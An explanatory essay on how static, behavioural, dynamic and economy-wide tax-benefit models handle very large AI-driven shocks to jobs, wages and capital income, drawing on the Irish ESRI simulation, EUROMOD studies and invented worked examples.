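# Static and behavioural microsimulation of very large AI shocks to work and income

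## What tax-benefit microsimulation does and what a very large AI shock would change

Tax-benefit microsimulation estimates how a country's taxes and benefits affect its households. Economists apply the tax and benefit rules to each household in a real sample, then add up the results to find what the rules cost the government and who gains or loses from them. Finance ministries use the method to cost reforms before enacting them, and academics use it to study poverty, inequality and the incentive to work. According to *Microsimulation and Policy Analysis* (Figari, Paulus and Sutherland, 2014), such models first appeared in the 1980s, once household surveys and enough computing power became available.

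Researchers now use the same models to study artificial intelligence (AI). Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) ran assumed changes in jobs, wages and capital income through the Irish model in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that builds open-source tax-benefit models, sketches similar work for the United States in *AI and Distributional Policy Research* (2025). Most uses of such models involve small changes, such as an extra percentage point on income tax or a rise in child benefit. An AI shock, meaning the change in jobs, wages and capital income that a modeller attributes to AI, could be far larger. Whether the models can give credible results for it depends largely on what they hold fixed.

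### The parts of a model

A model starts from data on individual households. EUROMOD covers all 27 EU member states and draws mainly on the EU Statistics on Income and Living Conditions survey. SWITCH, which Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute has run for three decades, uses a more detailed Irish version of that survey, covering about 4,000 households and 10,000 people a year. It takes most incomes from tax and welfare records. Official American models start from tax returns. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, runs its model on a representative sample of tax filers for each year of its budget projections (CBO 2018). The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, uses a public file of 207,696 returns for 2015.

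Tax records measure income well, but they leave out people who file no return and rarely show how many hours someone works. Surveys describe the household, but people under-report their income, and PolicyEngine notes that under-reporting is worse at higher incomes. Some modellers therefore combine sources. *Marginal Personal Income Tax Changes* (Green and Sonnewald, 2024) uses a Belgian model that starts from almost 7 million tax declarations and fills in family and working-time details from census and survey data. The match is accurate for the population as a whole but does not try to reconstruct any actual person.

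Because a survey of a few thousand households has to represent a whole country, statisticians give each household a weight, the number of households in the population that it represents. With the statistics office's original weights, the Irish survey for 2019 had 10 per cent fewer employees and 12 per cent more unemployed people than the larger Labour Force Survey. *SWITCH*, the paper that documents the model, describes how its developers recalculated the weights to match official totals for employment, benefit receipt, income bands and age. The correction matters because a 10 per cent error in the number of employees is as large as the job loss in one of the AI scenarios that Price and Suresh (2026) simulate for the research organisation RAND in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*.

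The data are also out of date, typically by two or three years and sometimes by much more. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* covers American models that still start from 2015 tax returns and age them forward. Modellers call this step uprating and usually use one index for each type of income. The *SWITCH* developers, for example, raise wages in line with average weekly earnings and investment income in line with GDP per head. This shortcut is reasonable in ordinary years, but it builds in an assumption about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to pay for work, because capital income can never grow faster than the economy. The developers also warn that a single index can mislead when high and low earners' pay grows at different rates.

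Modellers then write the tax and benefit rules as computer code. SWITCH calculates Irish child benefit in full, because entitlement depends only on the child's age. For disability benefits and contributory pensions, it takes eligibility from the survey data and calculates only the amount, because the survey has no medical details or contribution histories. The developers identify which unemployment benefit a person can claim from the one they already receive. Someone who loses a job only in the simulation receives no unemployment benefit in the survey, so the modeller has to assume an entitlement. Models also tend to assume that people pay all the tax they owe and claim every benefit they can, although users can relax the second assumption for some benefits.

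The output is disposable income, which is market income minus taxes plus benefits. In a notation close to that of Figari and colleagues:

*y = x + f(x, c, p)*

Here *x* is the household's market income from work, investments and private pensions, *c* is its characteristics (ages, children, who has a job), and *p* is the policy rules and the amounts of money in them. The function *f* gives benefits minus taxes. A modeller usually changes *p* and holds *x* and *c* fixed. An AI shock changes *x* and *c*, while the law stays the same, at least at first.

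### An invented household

Suppose a country has one tax and one benefit. The tax takes 30 per cent of earnings above 10,000 euros. The benefit pays 12,000 euros to a household with no earnings and shrinks by 50 cents for every euro earned, so it reaches zero at earnings of 24,000. A household whose one worker earns 40,000 pays 9,000 in tax, gets no benefit and has 31,000 to spend. If the worker loses the job, the household pays no tax and receives the full 12,000.

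The household's market income has fallen by 40,000, but its disposable income has fallen by only 19,000, because under the tax and benefit rules it pays 9,000 less in tax and now receives 12,000 in benefits. Economists call this cushioning, or automatic stabilisation, because it happens without any new decision by the government. It costs the state 21,000 in lost tax and added benefit payments.

The result changes if the worker keeps the job at lower pay:

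| Earnings after the shock | Tax | Benefit | Disposable income | Earnings lost | Loss cushioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (no shock) | 9,000 | 0 | 31,000 | 0 | n/a |
| 30,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) |
| 20,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 (40%) |
| 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 21,000 (52.5%) |

Four households that each take a pay cut of 10,000 lose as much in total wages as one household that loses a 40,000 job, but the pay cuts cost the state 12,000 and the job loss costs it 21,000. A forecast of the total wage bill is therefore not enough to work out the effect on the budget.

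The same calculation in reverse gives the participation tax rate, the share of earnings that a household loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits when someone takes a job. Returning to work at 40,000 raises disposable income by 19,000, so the rate is 1 − 19,000/40,000, or 52.5 per cent. If the only job on offer paid 15,000, disposable income would be 18,000, which is 6,000 more than the household has out of work, and the rate would be 60 per cent. Displaced workers may well face such low-paid offers, which is a reason to study how people respond to incentives as well as what they receive under the tax and benefit rules.

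Estimates for real countries use the same logic. In a 2012 study that Figari and colleagues summarise, Dolls and co-authors simulated a rise in unemployment that cut total household income by 5 per cent. Taxes and benefits absorbed 47 per cent of the loss across 19 EU countries and 34 per cent in the United States. When every household's income fell by 5 per cent instead, the figures were 38 and 32 per cent. Much of the gap comes from Europe's unemployment benefits, which cover more people and are more generous. In most countries these benefits run out after a set time, so they absorb less of the loss the longer people stay out of work.

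Microsimulation started from the observation that totals can hide what matters. In *A new type of socio-economic system*, Orcutt (1957) imagined 100 people who each produce one unit of output if they receive one or two units of input, and nothing if they receive none. If everyone gets one unit, output is 100. If half get two units and the rest get nothing, total input is the same but output falls to 50. Orcutt concluded that models should simulate individuals, households and firms directly, then add up the results. At each step, a simulated unit would face probabilities of marrying, dying, moving or changing job, and a random number would decide which event took place. He thought a computer such as the IBM 704 could handle tens of thousands of these units, and he and his colleagues had a working version by 1961, according to the National Academies. The tax-benefit models of the 1980s kept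 the individual households but dropped the random events, so they only calculated each household's taxes and benefits.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

That history helps explain why "static" and "dynamic" cause so much confusion. Economists use the two words for three different contrasts, and a model can be static in one sense and dynamic in another.

A purely static calculation estimates what Green and Sonnewald call the "day after effect" of a reform, before anyone has adjusted to it. They then add a labour supply model, which predicts how many hours each person would choose to work under the new tax schedule. Most specialists would call the combination a behavioural model. Predicted hours changed noticeably when they raised or lowered every tax rate by one percentage point, but hardly at all when they shifted the tax brackets by 1,000 euros.

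Dynamic microsimulation follows Orcutt's original plan and moves each simulated person forward through the years, using probabilities of events such as job loss, re-employment and retirement. Governments and academics use such models mainly for policies that take decades to have their full effect, such as pensions and long-term care. The National Academies note that static models are cheaper and simpler and can serve better for short-run projections.

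In Washington, "dynamic" has a third meaning, which concerns the economy as a whole. CBO's ordinary cost estimates already include some behaviour, such as people smoking less when the cigarette tax rises, an example given in the Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis*. Gullo's *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office* reserves "dynamic analysis" for changes in total output, such as those from more work or investment, and their effect on the budget. Under rules that CRS's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* traces back to 2003, the House of Representatives has asked for this kind of analysis alongside tax bills, but the official revenue estimate still holds output constant.

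The choice between a conventional and a dynamic estimate can change the answer a good deal. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* reports that the large American tax and spending bill of 2025 would cost $3.0 trillion over ten years on the conventional basis and $3.4 trillion on the dynamic one. In the dynamic estimate, faster growth reduces deficits by $85 billion before interest, but higher interest costs add $517 billion.

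An American estimate that leaves out these feedbacks may still include a lot of behaviour, but the European Commission's *EUROMOD* documentation describes its model as "static and non-behavioural", meaning that it accounts for neither changes in the population nor people's responses.

### What each family of model lets vary

Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models are the main economy-wide tool. They represent the whole economy in numbers and solve for the wages and prices at which supply equals demand. Set beside the three kinds of microsimulation, the differences look roughly like this, although individual models vary:

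| | Static | Behavioural | Dynamic microsimulation | Economy-wide (CGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Fixed unless the user changes them | People choose whether to work | People lose and find jobs with given probabilities | Employers' demand and workers' supply decide |
| Hours | Fixed unless the user changes them | People choose | Can change over a working life | Adjust with wages |
| Wages | Fixed apart from uprating | Usually fixed per hour | Follow estimated careers | Adjust until markets clear |
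| Prices | Fixed | Usually fixed | Come from outside forecasts | Adjust until markets clear |
| Capital income | Fixed apart from uprating | Usually fixed | Can grow with savings | Adjusts with the return to capital |
| Law | The user's choice | The user's choice | The user's choice | The user's choice, though a tax rate may adjust to balance the budget |

A modeller can increase unemployment in a static model in two ways. The first is to raise the weights of households that already contain unemployed people and lower those of similar households. This is quick, but as Figari and colleagues point out, it gives the newly unemployed the characteristics of those already unemployed, many of whom may have been out of work for years and used up their insurance benefits. The second is to pick particular workers in the data, take away their jobs and recalculate their taxes and benefits. The SWITCH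 developers did this for the pandemic. They used official counts of people on emergency payments and wage subsidies to decide how many workers to select in each industry, and gave extra weight to under-25s when choosing them.

Researchers can also combine these families of models. The University of Essex, where economists first developed EUROMOD, describes it as a platform that users can link to behavioural or macroeconomic models. In the simplest link, an economy-wide model produces new wages, prices and employment totals, and a microsimulation then adjusts individual households until they match those totals. The combined model still depends on the assumptions of its parts. Many CGE models assume that wages fall until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, which makes them poorly suited to estimating how many people AI will leave unemployed.

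The last row of the table is the same almost all the way across. None of these models predicts what a parliament will do.

### Why a transformative shock is different

An old tax-benefit model would still work well even if AI doubled every income, as long as parliament doubled every threshold and benefit too. Figari and colleagues note that doubling all incomes and all the amounts in the law typically doubles disposable incomes. In the invented country, earnings of 80,000 with a tax threshold of 20,000 leave the household 62,000, exactly twice the original 31,000. Problems arise when incomes change at different rates from one another or from the amounts in the law.

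A transformative AI shock would take a microsimulation model outside the range of its data. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, considers the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, and Price and Suresh simulate a hypothetical case in which it displaces all of it. No household survey describes a country like that. Even a moderate shock is hard to model. To take unemployment from 5 to 20 per cent by reweighting, a modeller has to quadruple the weights of the unemployed, and a few unusual households can then have a large effect on the results. Labour supply models have a related weakness, because economists estimate them from choices people made under roughly present conditions. Figari and colleagues doubt that the usual models would correctly capture how people respond to replacing a whole tax-benefit system with a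 basic income and a flat tax. A shock that removes jobs seems at least as hard to model, since people's preferences about hours are of little use for predicting employment when no jobs are available.

Wages and the labour share would also move together, and a static model does not track where lost wages go. When the invented worker loses a 40,000 job, some of that money may in reality become profit for the employer or for the company that supplies the AI, but the simulation leaves this out. If all of it became profit and the state taxed profits at 20 per cent (another invented figure), the treasury would recover 8,000 and its net loss would be 13,000 instead of 21,000. Price and Suresh find that in the United States, higher company profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on labour unless corporate tax rates rose significantly. A modeller has to supply figures for the profits, their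 owners and the tax on them from outside the model, or link the household model to one that generates them.

Governments would probably change the law during a large AI shock, as Ireland did in 2020 when it introduced a new unemployment payment and a wage subsidy in response to the pandemic. A simulation of the job losses under the previous rules would have got both household incomes and the public finances wrong. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) pairs long-term scenarios of job displacement, inequality and a rising capital share with possible changes in taxes, support for laid-off workers and the ownership of capital. Holding the law constant is still useful because it shows how much the present system would absorb by itself, but it becomes less plausible as a prediction the larger the shock.

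Economists take roughly five positions on how to proceed. Some defend the static model, which applies the tax and benefit rules well, and would impose the shock as an explicit assumption while holding everything else fixed. A second group thinks this leaves out too much and wants a behavioural model, because taxes and benefits affect who looks for work and what pay they accept. Supporters of dynamic microsimulation object that a single-year snapshot omits people's later changes, such as finding new work, exhausting their benefits or retiring early. Those who favour economy-wide models argue that wages, prices and profits must be determined together so that they are consistent. A fifth group would stop trying to forecast such a shock and instead publish scenarios that show what follows if their assumptions hold. PolicyEngine takes this last view of its own AI work, which it presents as a way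 to compare policy responses "rather than forecasting AI's economic impacts".

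## The case for static microsimulation

Economists who defend the static model do so for a limited purpose. The user chooses how many jobs disappear, who held them, and what happens to pay and investment income, and the model only applies the tax and benefit rules. The result is a conditional projection, which shows what follows if the user's assumptions hold. A forecast would also include a claim that they will hold, or an estimate of how likely they are to.

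Static microsimulation suits AI shocks because economists know the tax and benefit rules far better than they know the size of the shock. Nobody knows how many jobs AI will remove by 2030, but the law sets the tax rates and how fast a benefit shrinks as a partner's pay rises. The combined effect of such rules is hard to guess without a model. In the invented country of the previous section, a single person who loses a job paying 20,000 euros sees disposable income fall from 19,000 to 12,000, so taxes and benefits absorb 65 per cent of the loss. If the same job is lost by one member of a couple who each earn 20,000 and pay tax separately, the household's disposable income falls from 34,000 to 19,000. Taxes and benefits then absorb only 25 per cent of the loss, because the other partner's pay reduces the benefit to 2,000.

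The arrangement also keeps disagreement about the size of the shock separate from the tax and benefit rules. Someone who finds a 7 per cent job loss implausible can enter 2 or 20 per cent and run the model again.

### Two tax systems under one shock

Estimating the difference between two policies is safer than predicting the outcome of either, because a mistake about the shock affects both estimates and partly cancels out. Suppose the invented country has 100 workers, each earning 40,000 and each the only earner in a household, and the government considers raising its benefit from 12,000 to 15,000. Each lost job would then cost the state 24,000 instead of 21,000. If a modeller assumes that seven workers will lose their jobs and ten do, the estimated cost under the present rules is 147,000 and the true cost is 210,000, an error of 63,000. The estimated extra cost of the reform is 21,000 and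 the true extra cost is 30,000, an error of 9,000. With either number of job losses, the reform raises their cost by a seventh.

The cancelling works for the size of a shock but much less well for its form. If AI cuts everyone's pay to 30,000 euros and removes no jobs, the higher benefit helps nobody, because it runs out at that level of earnings. A cut in the tax rate from 30 to 25 per cent would now give each household 1,000 euros, although it would have given nothing to a household with no earnings. A modeller who compared the two reforms using only job losses would recommend the wrong one. The comparison also assumes that people behave the same way under both systems, which is the main objection of those who want a labour supply model.

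Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023) compared real tax systems in this way in *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*. They first estimated what industrial robots did to work in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018. They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education, and used robot adoption in five other countries to separate the robots' effect from local conditions. In groups whose exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, wages grew about 4 per cent less and the employment rate ended up 2 percentage points lower. They then removed these effects from the 2018 household data and ran EUROMOD on both the original and the adjusted data.

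Robots changed inequality in disposable income very little. The usual measure is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one household has everything. The contribution of robots ranged from a fall of 1.2 per cent of the index in Czechia to a rise of 1.5 per cent in Slovakia. Most of the cushioning came from benefits and little from taxes. In most countries household composition slightly amplified the shock, according to the detailed results, although the abstract says that households absorbed part of it by pooling their earnings. Amplification seems to happen more where people in routine jobs tend to live together.

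Next they replaced the 2018 tax and benefit rules with those of 2006 and kept the same robot shock. The older rules would have cushioned the shock noticeably better in Romania, Slovakia and Belgium and worse in Germany, and made almost no difference elsewhere. An error in the estimated wage effect would affect both runs, so this finding is more reliable than any single estimate of how robots affected incomes.

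That shock was based on twelve years of recorded outcomes. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI, so a modeller has to assume a shock, and some organisations build their work around that limitation. PolicyEngine proposes to run the same AI shock through current law, a universal basic income, a larger safety net, higher taxes on capital and mixtures of these, and it declines to say which policy is best.

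### Employers move first

Leaving out workers' choices may matter less in the first months of an AI shock, because employers make the early decisions. When a firm closes a team or stops recruiting, the number of jobs it offers does not depend on how many hours its workers want to work.

Some early evidence suggests that employers are acting in this way. The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reports a conference at which Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, described changes in hiring in the sectors that have made most effective use of AI. These changes don't show how many jobs have been lost, but they fit the argument because hiring is an employer's decision.

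A static simulation normally takes jobs away from people who have them, so it does not capture a hiring freeze well. A freeze mostly hurts people without jobs, such as graduates and those already unemployed. They lose no recorded wage, and many have paid too few contributions to qualify for unemployment insurance. The cost to the state and the distribution of losses would therefore differ from those in a simulation of job losses.

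The argument weakens after a year or so, when displaced workers start to accept jobs at lower pay, retrain or retire.

### The Irish study: from exposure scores to lost jobs

The fullest application to AI so far is the report that Doorley and colleagues wrote for the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) and the Irish Department of Finance in April 2026. Their starting point is an AI exposure index, a score for how far an occupation's tasks could be done or assisted by AI. Felten, Raj and Seamans published the version they use in 2021. It takes 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and hand–eye coordination, from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each ability *j* gets a score *A_j* for how closely it relates to ten AI applications, such as image generation and language modelling, according to a survey of gig workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The exposure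 of occupation *i* is a weighted average:

*E_i = Σ_j (A_j × L_ij × I_ij) / Σ_j (L_ij × I_ij)*

Here *L_ij* is how much the occupation uses the ability and *I_ij* is how important the ability is to the occupation. The score does not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. It is also relative, so it shows which occupations are more exposed than others but does not give the probability of losing a job.

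To separate replacement from help, Pizzinelli and colleagues added a complementarity score, *θ*, in 2023. It is higher for occupations that involve responsibility for other people's health, face-to-face contact or long training, where employers are more likely to keep a person in charge. The adjusted exposure is:

*C_i = E_i × (1 − (θ_i − θ_min))*

The lowest complementarity score, *θ_min*, is 0.31, for sewing machine operators. Two occupations with the same exposure score of 6 can have very different adjusted scores. An occupation with a *θ* of 0.31 stays at 6, while one with a *θ* of 0.61 falls to 4.2.

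The Irish survey is too small to analyse hundreds of occupations separately, so the economists averaged the scores within 39 broader groups, weighting each occupation by its number of employees in the 2022 census. They then rescaled the results so that the least exposed group, health professionals, scored zero. The most exposed, general and keyboard clerks, scored 3.83.

Next they shared out the job losses. The formula printed in the report gives each group's share of all the jobs lost, which is proportional to its employment multiplied by its score. Dividing by the group's employment gives the loss rate that the authors tabulate:

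*r_g = T × C_g / C̄*

*T* is the loss across the whole economy, *C_g* is the group's score and *C̄* is the average score weighted by employment, about 1.49. If *T* is 7 per cent, keyboard clerks lose 7 × 3.83 / 1.49, or 18 per cent, of their jobs. Business and administration professionals lose 11.4 per cent, teachers 5.3 per cent and health professionals none.

A random draw then decides which members of each group lose their jobs. Because a single draw could pick a few unusual households with large weights, the economists averaged the results of 50 draws. Their confidence intervals for the share of people losing their jobs cover only the variation between draws, not the much larger uncertainty about the 7 per cent itself.

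The draw does not take age into account. The paper acknowledges that young and inexperienced workers may be more at risk, but relies on the fact that many of them work in entry-level occupations with their own scores. The evidence on whether young workers are more at risk is unsettled. Attendees at the conference that The Irish Times covered heard that young and mature workers had so far suffered about equally.

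The simulation treats everyone who loses a job as unemployed for more than nine months. By then Irish workers have exhausted their contributory benefit, which depends on past social insurance payments, and can claim only means-tested support. The results are therefore harsher than they would be for the first few months, and they exclude Ireland's new Pay-Related Benefit, which could soften short spells out of work. The simulation also assumes that nobody finds new work, an assumption that supporters of dynamic microsimulation reject.

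Those who keep their jobs get an average pay rise of 2.6 per cent, with larger rises in occupations with high complementarity. The paper takes this figure from Briggs and Kodnani's 2023 study and describes it both as growth in workers' productivity and as the median wage effect in earlier research. If employers kept part of the productivity gain, wages would rise by less.

The return on capital rises by 0.4 percentage points, from 1.005 to 1.405 per cent. The starting rate is the average interest rate on long-term bank deposits in 2022. From that base, the rise increases a household's interest and dividends by about 40 per cent, but if the economists had assumed that savings earn 4 per cent, the increase would have been only 10 per cent. Rent does not change. Surveys of this kind miss much of the income of the very rich.

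### What the simulation found

Job losses rise steeply with income, from 0.7 per cent of people in the poorest tenth of the population to more than 5 per cent in each of the richest two tenths. Poorer households have fewer workers, and well-paid office work scores high on the exposure index. Spreading the same shock evenly across occupations reduced the losses of high-income households.

Market income falls by about 1 per cent of disposable income in the lowest tenth and 6 per cent in the ninth. The top tenth loses slightly less than the ninth because it owns most of the capital. Taxes and benefits offset almost all of the loss in the bottom two tenths and about half at the top, so the ninth tenth ends up roughly 3 per cent worse off. Pay rises do little to change this pattern because they are close to 2.6 per cent at every income level.

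Income inequality, as measured by the Gini index, rises by between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points across the scenarios, even though the rich lose more than the poor. The rise is smallest when only the return on capital increases, and largest in a scenario with heavy job losses and large pay rises.

A small example shows why both findings can be true. Ten households live in the invented country, one on the 12,000 benefit and nine on 31,000. One of the nine loses a job and falls to 12,000. The nine better-off households have lost 6.8 per cent on average and the poorest has lost nothing, so a chart by starting income shows the rich bearing the whole loss. But there are now two poor households instead of one, and the Gini index has risen from 0.06 to 0.11. Averages by starting income hide that a few households lose a great deal while most lose nothing.

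A further grid of 50 scenarios covers job losses of up to 10 per cent and pay rises of up to 5 per cent. The best-off third of households loses 6 per cent of its income if 10 per cent of jobs go and pay does not rise, and gains 4 per cent if pay rises by 5 per cent and no jobs go. Moderate job losses with pay rises of a similar percentage leave average income unchanged. Net revenue, meaning income tax and social insurance minus welfare spending, falls by nearly a quarter in the worst case and rises by 14 per cent in the best. This measure excludes corporation tax, which accounts for about 32 per cent of Irish tax revenue.

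A finance ministry can use the grid to see how quickly job losses offset the revenue gain from higher pay. The results range from a fall of a quarter to a rise of 14 per cent, which is too wide to be useful as a revenue forecast.

Even the people who publish the results can easily misread them. ESRI's press release for the study, *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, lists as a finding that AI adoption "is likely to lead to job losses". That cannot be a result of the simulation, because the job losses were an input. The rise in the Gini index is a result, but it also depends on an assumption, that nobody who loses a job finds another.

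### Where the allocation formula breaks

Doorley and colleagues stop at a 10 per cent loss of jobs, where keyboard clerks would lose about 26 per cent of theirs. Their formula is a straight line, and nothing in it stops a loss rate from passing 100 per cent. The last two columns here extend it to larger shocks, using the published scores and the average of 1.49:

| Occupation group | Score | 7% of all jobs lost (published) | 20% lost (calculated) | 40% lost (calculated) |
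|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 3.83 | 18.0% | 51% | 103% |
| IT professionals | 2.90 | 13.7% | 39% | 78% |
| Business and administration professionals | 2.43 | 11.4% | 33% | 65% |
| Sales workers | 1.90 | 9.0% | 26% | 51% |
| Teachers | 1.11 | 5.3% | 15% | 30% |
| Building trades | 0.14 | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| Health professionals | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

All keyboard clerks have lost their jobs by the time the economy-wide job loss reaches 1.49 / 3.83, or about 39 per cent. The same is true of clerks who handle accounts and stock records at about 44 per cent. A modeller can cap each group's loss at 100 per cent and move the excess losses to other occupations, but the total still cannot exceed about 95 per cent, because health professionals make up 4.9 per cent of employment and always keep their jobs. The modeller therefore cannot simulate the complete displacement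 that Price and Suresh consider.

The choice of zero is a problem well before the shock reaches 39 per cent. Health professionals lose no jobs only because the scores were rescaled so that the lowest became zero. Before the rescaling, they scored 3.73 and keyboard clerks 5.67. With the original scores, the same formula would have a 7 per cent shock eliminate about 5.8 per cent of health professionals' jobs and about 8.9 per cent of keyboard clerks' jobs, and the clerks' jobs would not run out until 79 per cent of all jobs had gone. Both versions rank occupations identically, and the index measures only relative exposure, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Yet the rescaling doubles the loss for clerks and determines whether health professionals can lose any jobs to AI.

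An exposure index does not include a theory of which jobs go next once the most exposed have gone. This hardly matters to the overall result for a shock of 1 or 2 per cent, but for a very large shock the modeller needs a separate theory.

An older design avoids the arithmetic problem of an occupation losing more jobs than it has. In *Socio-Economic Performance of European Welfare States in Technology-Induced Employment Scenarios*, Pulkka and Simanainen (2021) treated the estimated probability that each type of job could be automated as the share of workers who would lose their jobs. The shares ran from 34 to 64 per cent in one version and from 28 to 57 per cent in the other. Using EUROMOD for the 27 current EU countries and the United Kingdom, they gave each displaced worker the income, benefits and work history of a long-term unemployed person of the same sex and a similar age and education.

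Government revenue from taxes and social insurance fell by an average of 38 per cent in the harsher version and 32 per cent in the milder one, and social spending rose by 19 and 16 per cent. Poverty, measured against a fixed poverty line, rose by 21 and 17 percentage points. In a simulated good outcome, with unemployment halved in every country, budgets improved by an average of 8 per cent of revenue and poverty fell by only 3 percentage points. Neither outcome is a prediction, and the study's main aim was to rank countries by how well their welfare systems would cope. The Nordic and Benelux countries and France were best at limiting poverty and inequality in the mass unemployment scenario.

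In their results, the average Gini index rose by 0.05 in both versions, although poverty rose by 4 points more in the harsher one. The invented country may show why. When households have incomes of either 12,000 or 31,000, the Gini index rises as more of them fall to the lower income, peaks when about 62 per cent have done so, and then declines, reaching zero when everyone is equally poor. A huge shock can therefore do serious harm while barely changing the Gini index, so any static simulation on this scale should also report poverty and average income.

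### Old inputs and newer indices

The 7 per cent in the Irish study comes from an estimate that Briggs and Kodnani made for the bank Goldman Sachs in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They assumed that AI would replace any American job in which at least half the tasks were open to automation. Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) call the scenario an "upper bound" in *AI & income inequality in Ireland*, the slides that accompany the study. It is an upper bound only relative to other published estimates, such as Acemoglu's figure of about 1 per cent, and the effects of AI systems several years later could be larger. In October 2026, the Department of Finance drew attention to medium-term risks to employment from AI, according to The Irish Times' *Will AI kill our rosy jobs growth forecasts?* (2026).

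The exposure scores are older still, dating from 2021, before generative AI spread into offices. The authors got very similar losses at each income level with a second index, which Tolan and colleagues built for European jobs from 328 tests of AI systems. This is reassuring about the scoring method, but the second index also dates from 2021, so the comparison could not show whether generative AI has changed the pattern.

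Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era*, update the scoring to 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They link 352 tests of AI to 127 occupations and find that exposure has risen exponentially for every category of worker. Highly skilled occupations remain more exposed than elementary ones. The abilities that recent AI research affects most, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, matter in almost every job.

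The Irish formula would not use the main finding. If every group's score doubled, the average would also double and each loss rate would stay the same. If every score rose by the same amount, the rescaling to zero would subtract that amount. A general rise in exposure can enter the simulation only through the total, *T*, which still comes from 2023. Updating the index without updating the total would therefore change who loses a job but not how many jobs are lost.

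Different people would lose, though. *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations* (Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez, 2025) places teachers among the occupations AI affects most and cleaners among those it affects much less. In the Irish simulation, by contrast, cleaners lose 6.9 per cent of their jobs and teachers 5.3 per cent. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because AI can change a teacher's work a great deal without replacing the teacher, which the complementarity adjustment is meant to allow for. Still, switching between the two approaches would move job losses between households with very different incomes and benefit entitlements.

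Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* presents an International Labour Organization index that sorts detailed occupations into six bands, from not exposed to the highest of four grades of exposure. The bands avoid false precision, but a modeller would have to invent a number for each to use them in a formula like the Irish one.

All of these indices describe what AI could do. *Challenges and opportunities for the EU labour market from AI development* also measures what investors are funding, using a score based on start-ups whose products could replace a particular job, and reports a gap between potential and actual exposure. A simulation of any given year needs actual exposure, which economists have had the least chance to measure.

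## The case for modelling labour supply

Economists who favour a behavioural model object to holding hours fixed, because a large AI shock could change pay a great deal and governments might respond with transfers much bigger than today's. Some people whose pay halves will decide that their job no longer covers the cost of childcare and commuting. A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would let some people cut their hours, and the taxes that finance it would give others a reason to do the same. Wage subsidies, which top up low pay, are meant to encourage work, but a static costing counts people already in low-paid jobs and not those who would take one because of the subsidy.

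Even a modest reform can cost much more once people respond to it. *Accounting for Behavioral Effects in Microsimulation* (Ollonqvist, Tervola and colleagues, 2024) examines a 2020 Finnish package that raised unemployment benefits by 10 to 30 euros a month, increased minimum pensions and changed several taxes. Its estimated cost was 230 million euros a year in the static simulation and 430 million when the model allowed for people working slightly less, although the assumed responses were fairly weak. These responses barely affected inequality, because the changes in earnings were similar across income groups.

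Allowing for behavioural responses can change which wage subsidy looks cheaper. *'Making Work Pay' in a Rationed Labour Market* (Bargain, Caliendo and colleagues) compares two German schemes: the 2003 "mini-job" reform, which lowered social contributions for people with low monthly earnings, and a hypothetical bonus for people with low hourly wages, based on a Belgian scheme. Before any response, the bonus cost 3.09 billion euros a year and the mini-job reform 1.89 billion. After responses, the net costs were about the same, because the bonus drew more people into full-time work. The bonus cost about 19,000 euros for each extra person in work, compared with 44,000 for the mini-job reform.

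### Choosing from a short list of hours

Most behavioural models follow an approach that van Soest set out in 1995, in which each person picks from a few possible working weeks. Economists call these discrete choice models. Each option *j* has a value *V_j* that depends on the income and free time it offers, and the probability of choosing it is:

*P_j = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)*

The static model calculates the household's disposable income for each option on the list by multiplying the hours by the person's hourly wage and applying the tax and benefit rules. *A structural analysis of labour supply and involuntary unemployment in the Netherlands* (De Boer, 2015) gives each adult six options. A couple has 36 combinations, so the model runs the tax-benefit calculation 36 times for that household.

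Suppose the single earner in the invented country is paid 20 euros an hour and can work 0, 20 or 40 hours a week, for 0, 20,000 or 40,000 euros a year. Let the value of option *j* be *V_j = 2 ln(y_j) − 0.02 h_j*, where *y_j* is disposable income and *h_j* is weekly hours. The first term rises more slowly as income grows, so an extra 1,000 euros matters less to a richer household.

| | Disposable income at 0, 20 and 40 hours | Not working | 20 hours | 40 hours |
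|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules and pay | 12,000; 19,000; 31,000 | 17.6% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Benefit raised to 15,000 | 15,000; 22,000; 31,000 | 22.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |
| Hourly pay halved | 12,000; 17,000; 19,000 | 28.8% | 38.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic income of 10,000 added | 22,000; 29,000; 41,000 | 26.8% | 31.3% | 41.9% |

In a static costing, the higher benefit costs the state about 1,400 euros per person, since it gives 3,000 euros to everyone working 20 hours or fewer. When people can change their hours, the cost is about 3,100 euros, because some full-time workers stop paying tax and start claiming the benefit. Halving hourly pay costs the state about 6,600 euros per person if hours stay the same and 8,800 if they change. The weights of 2 and 0.02 are invented, and they produce stronger responses than most estimated models do.

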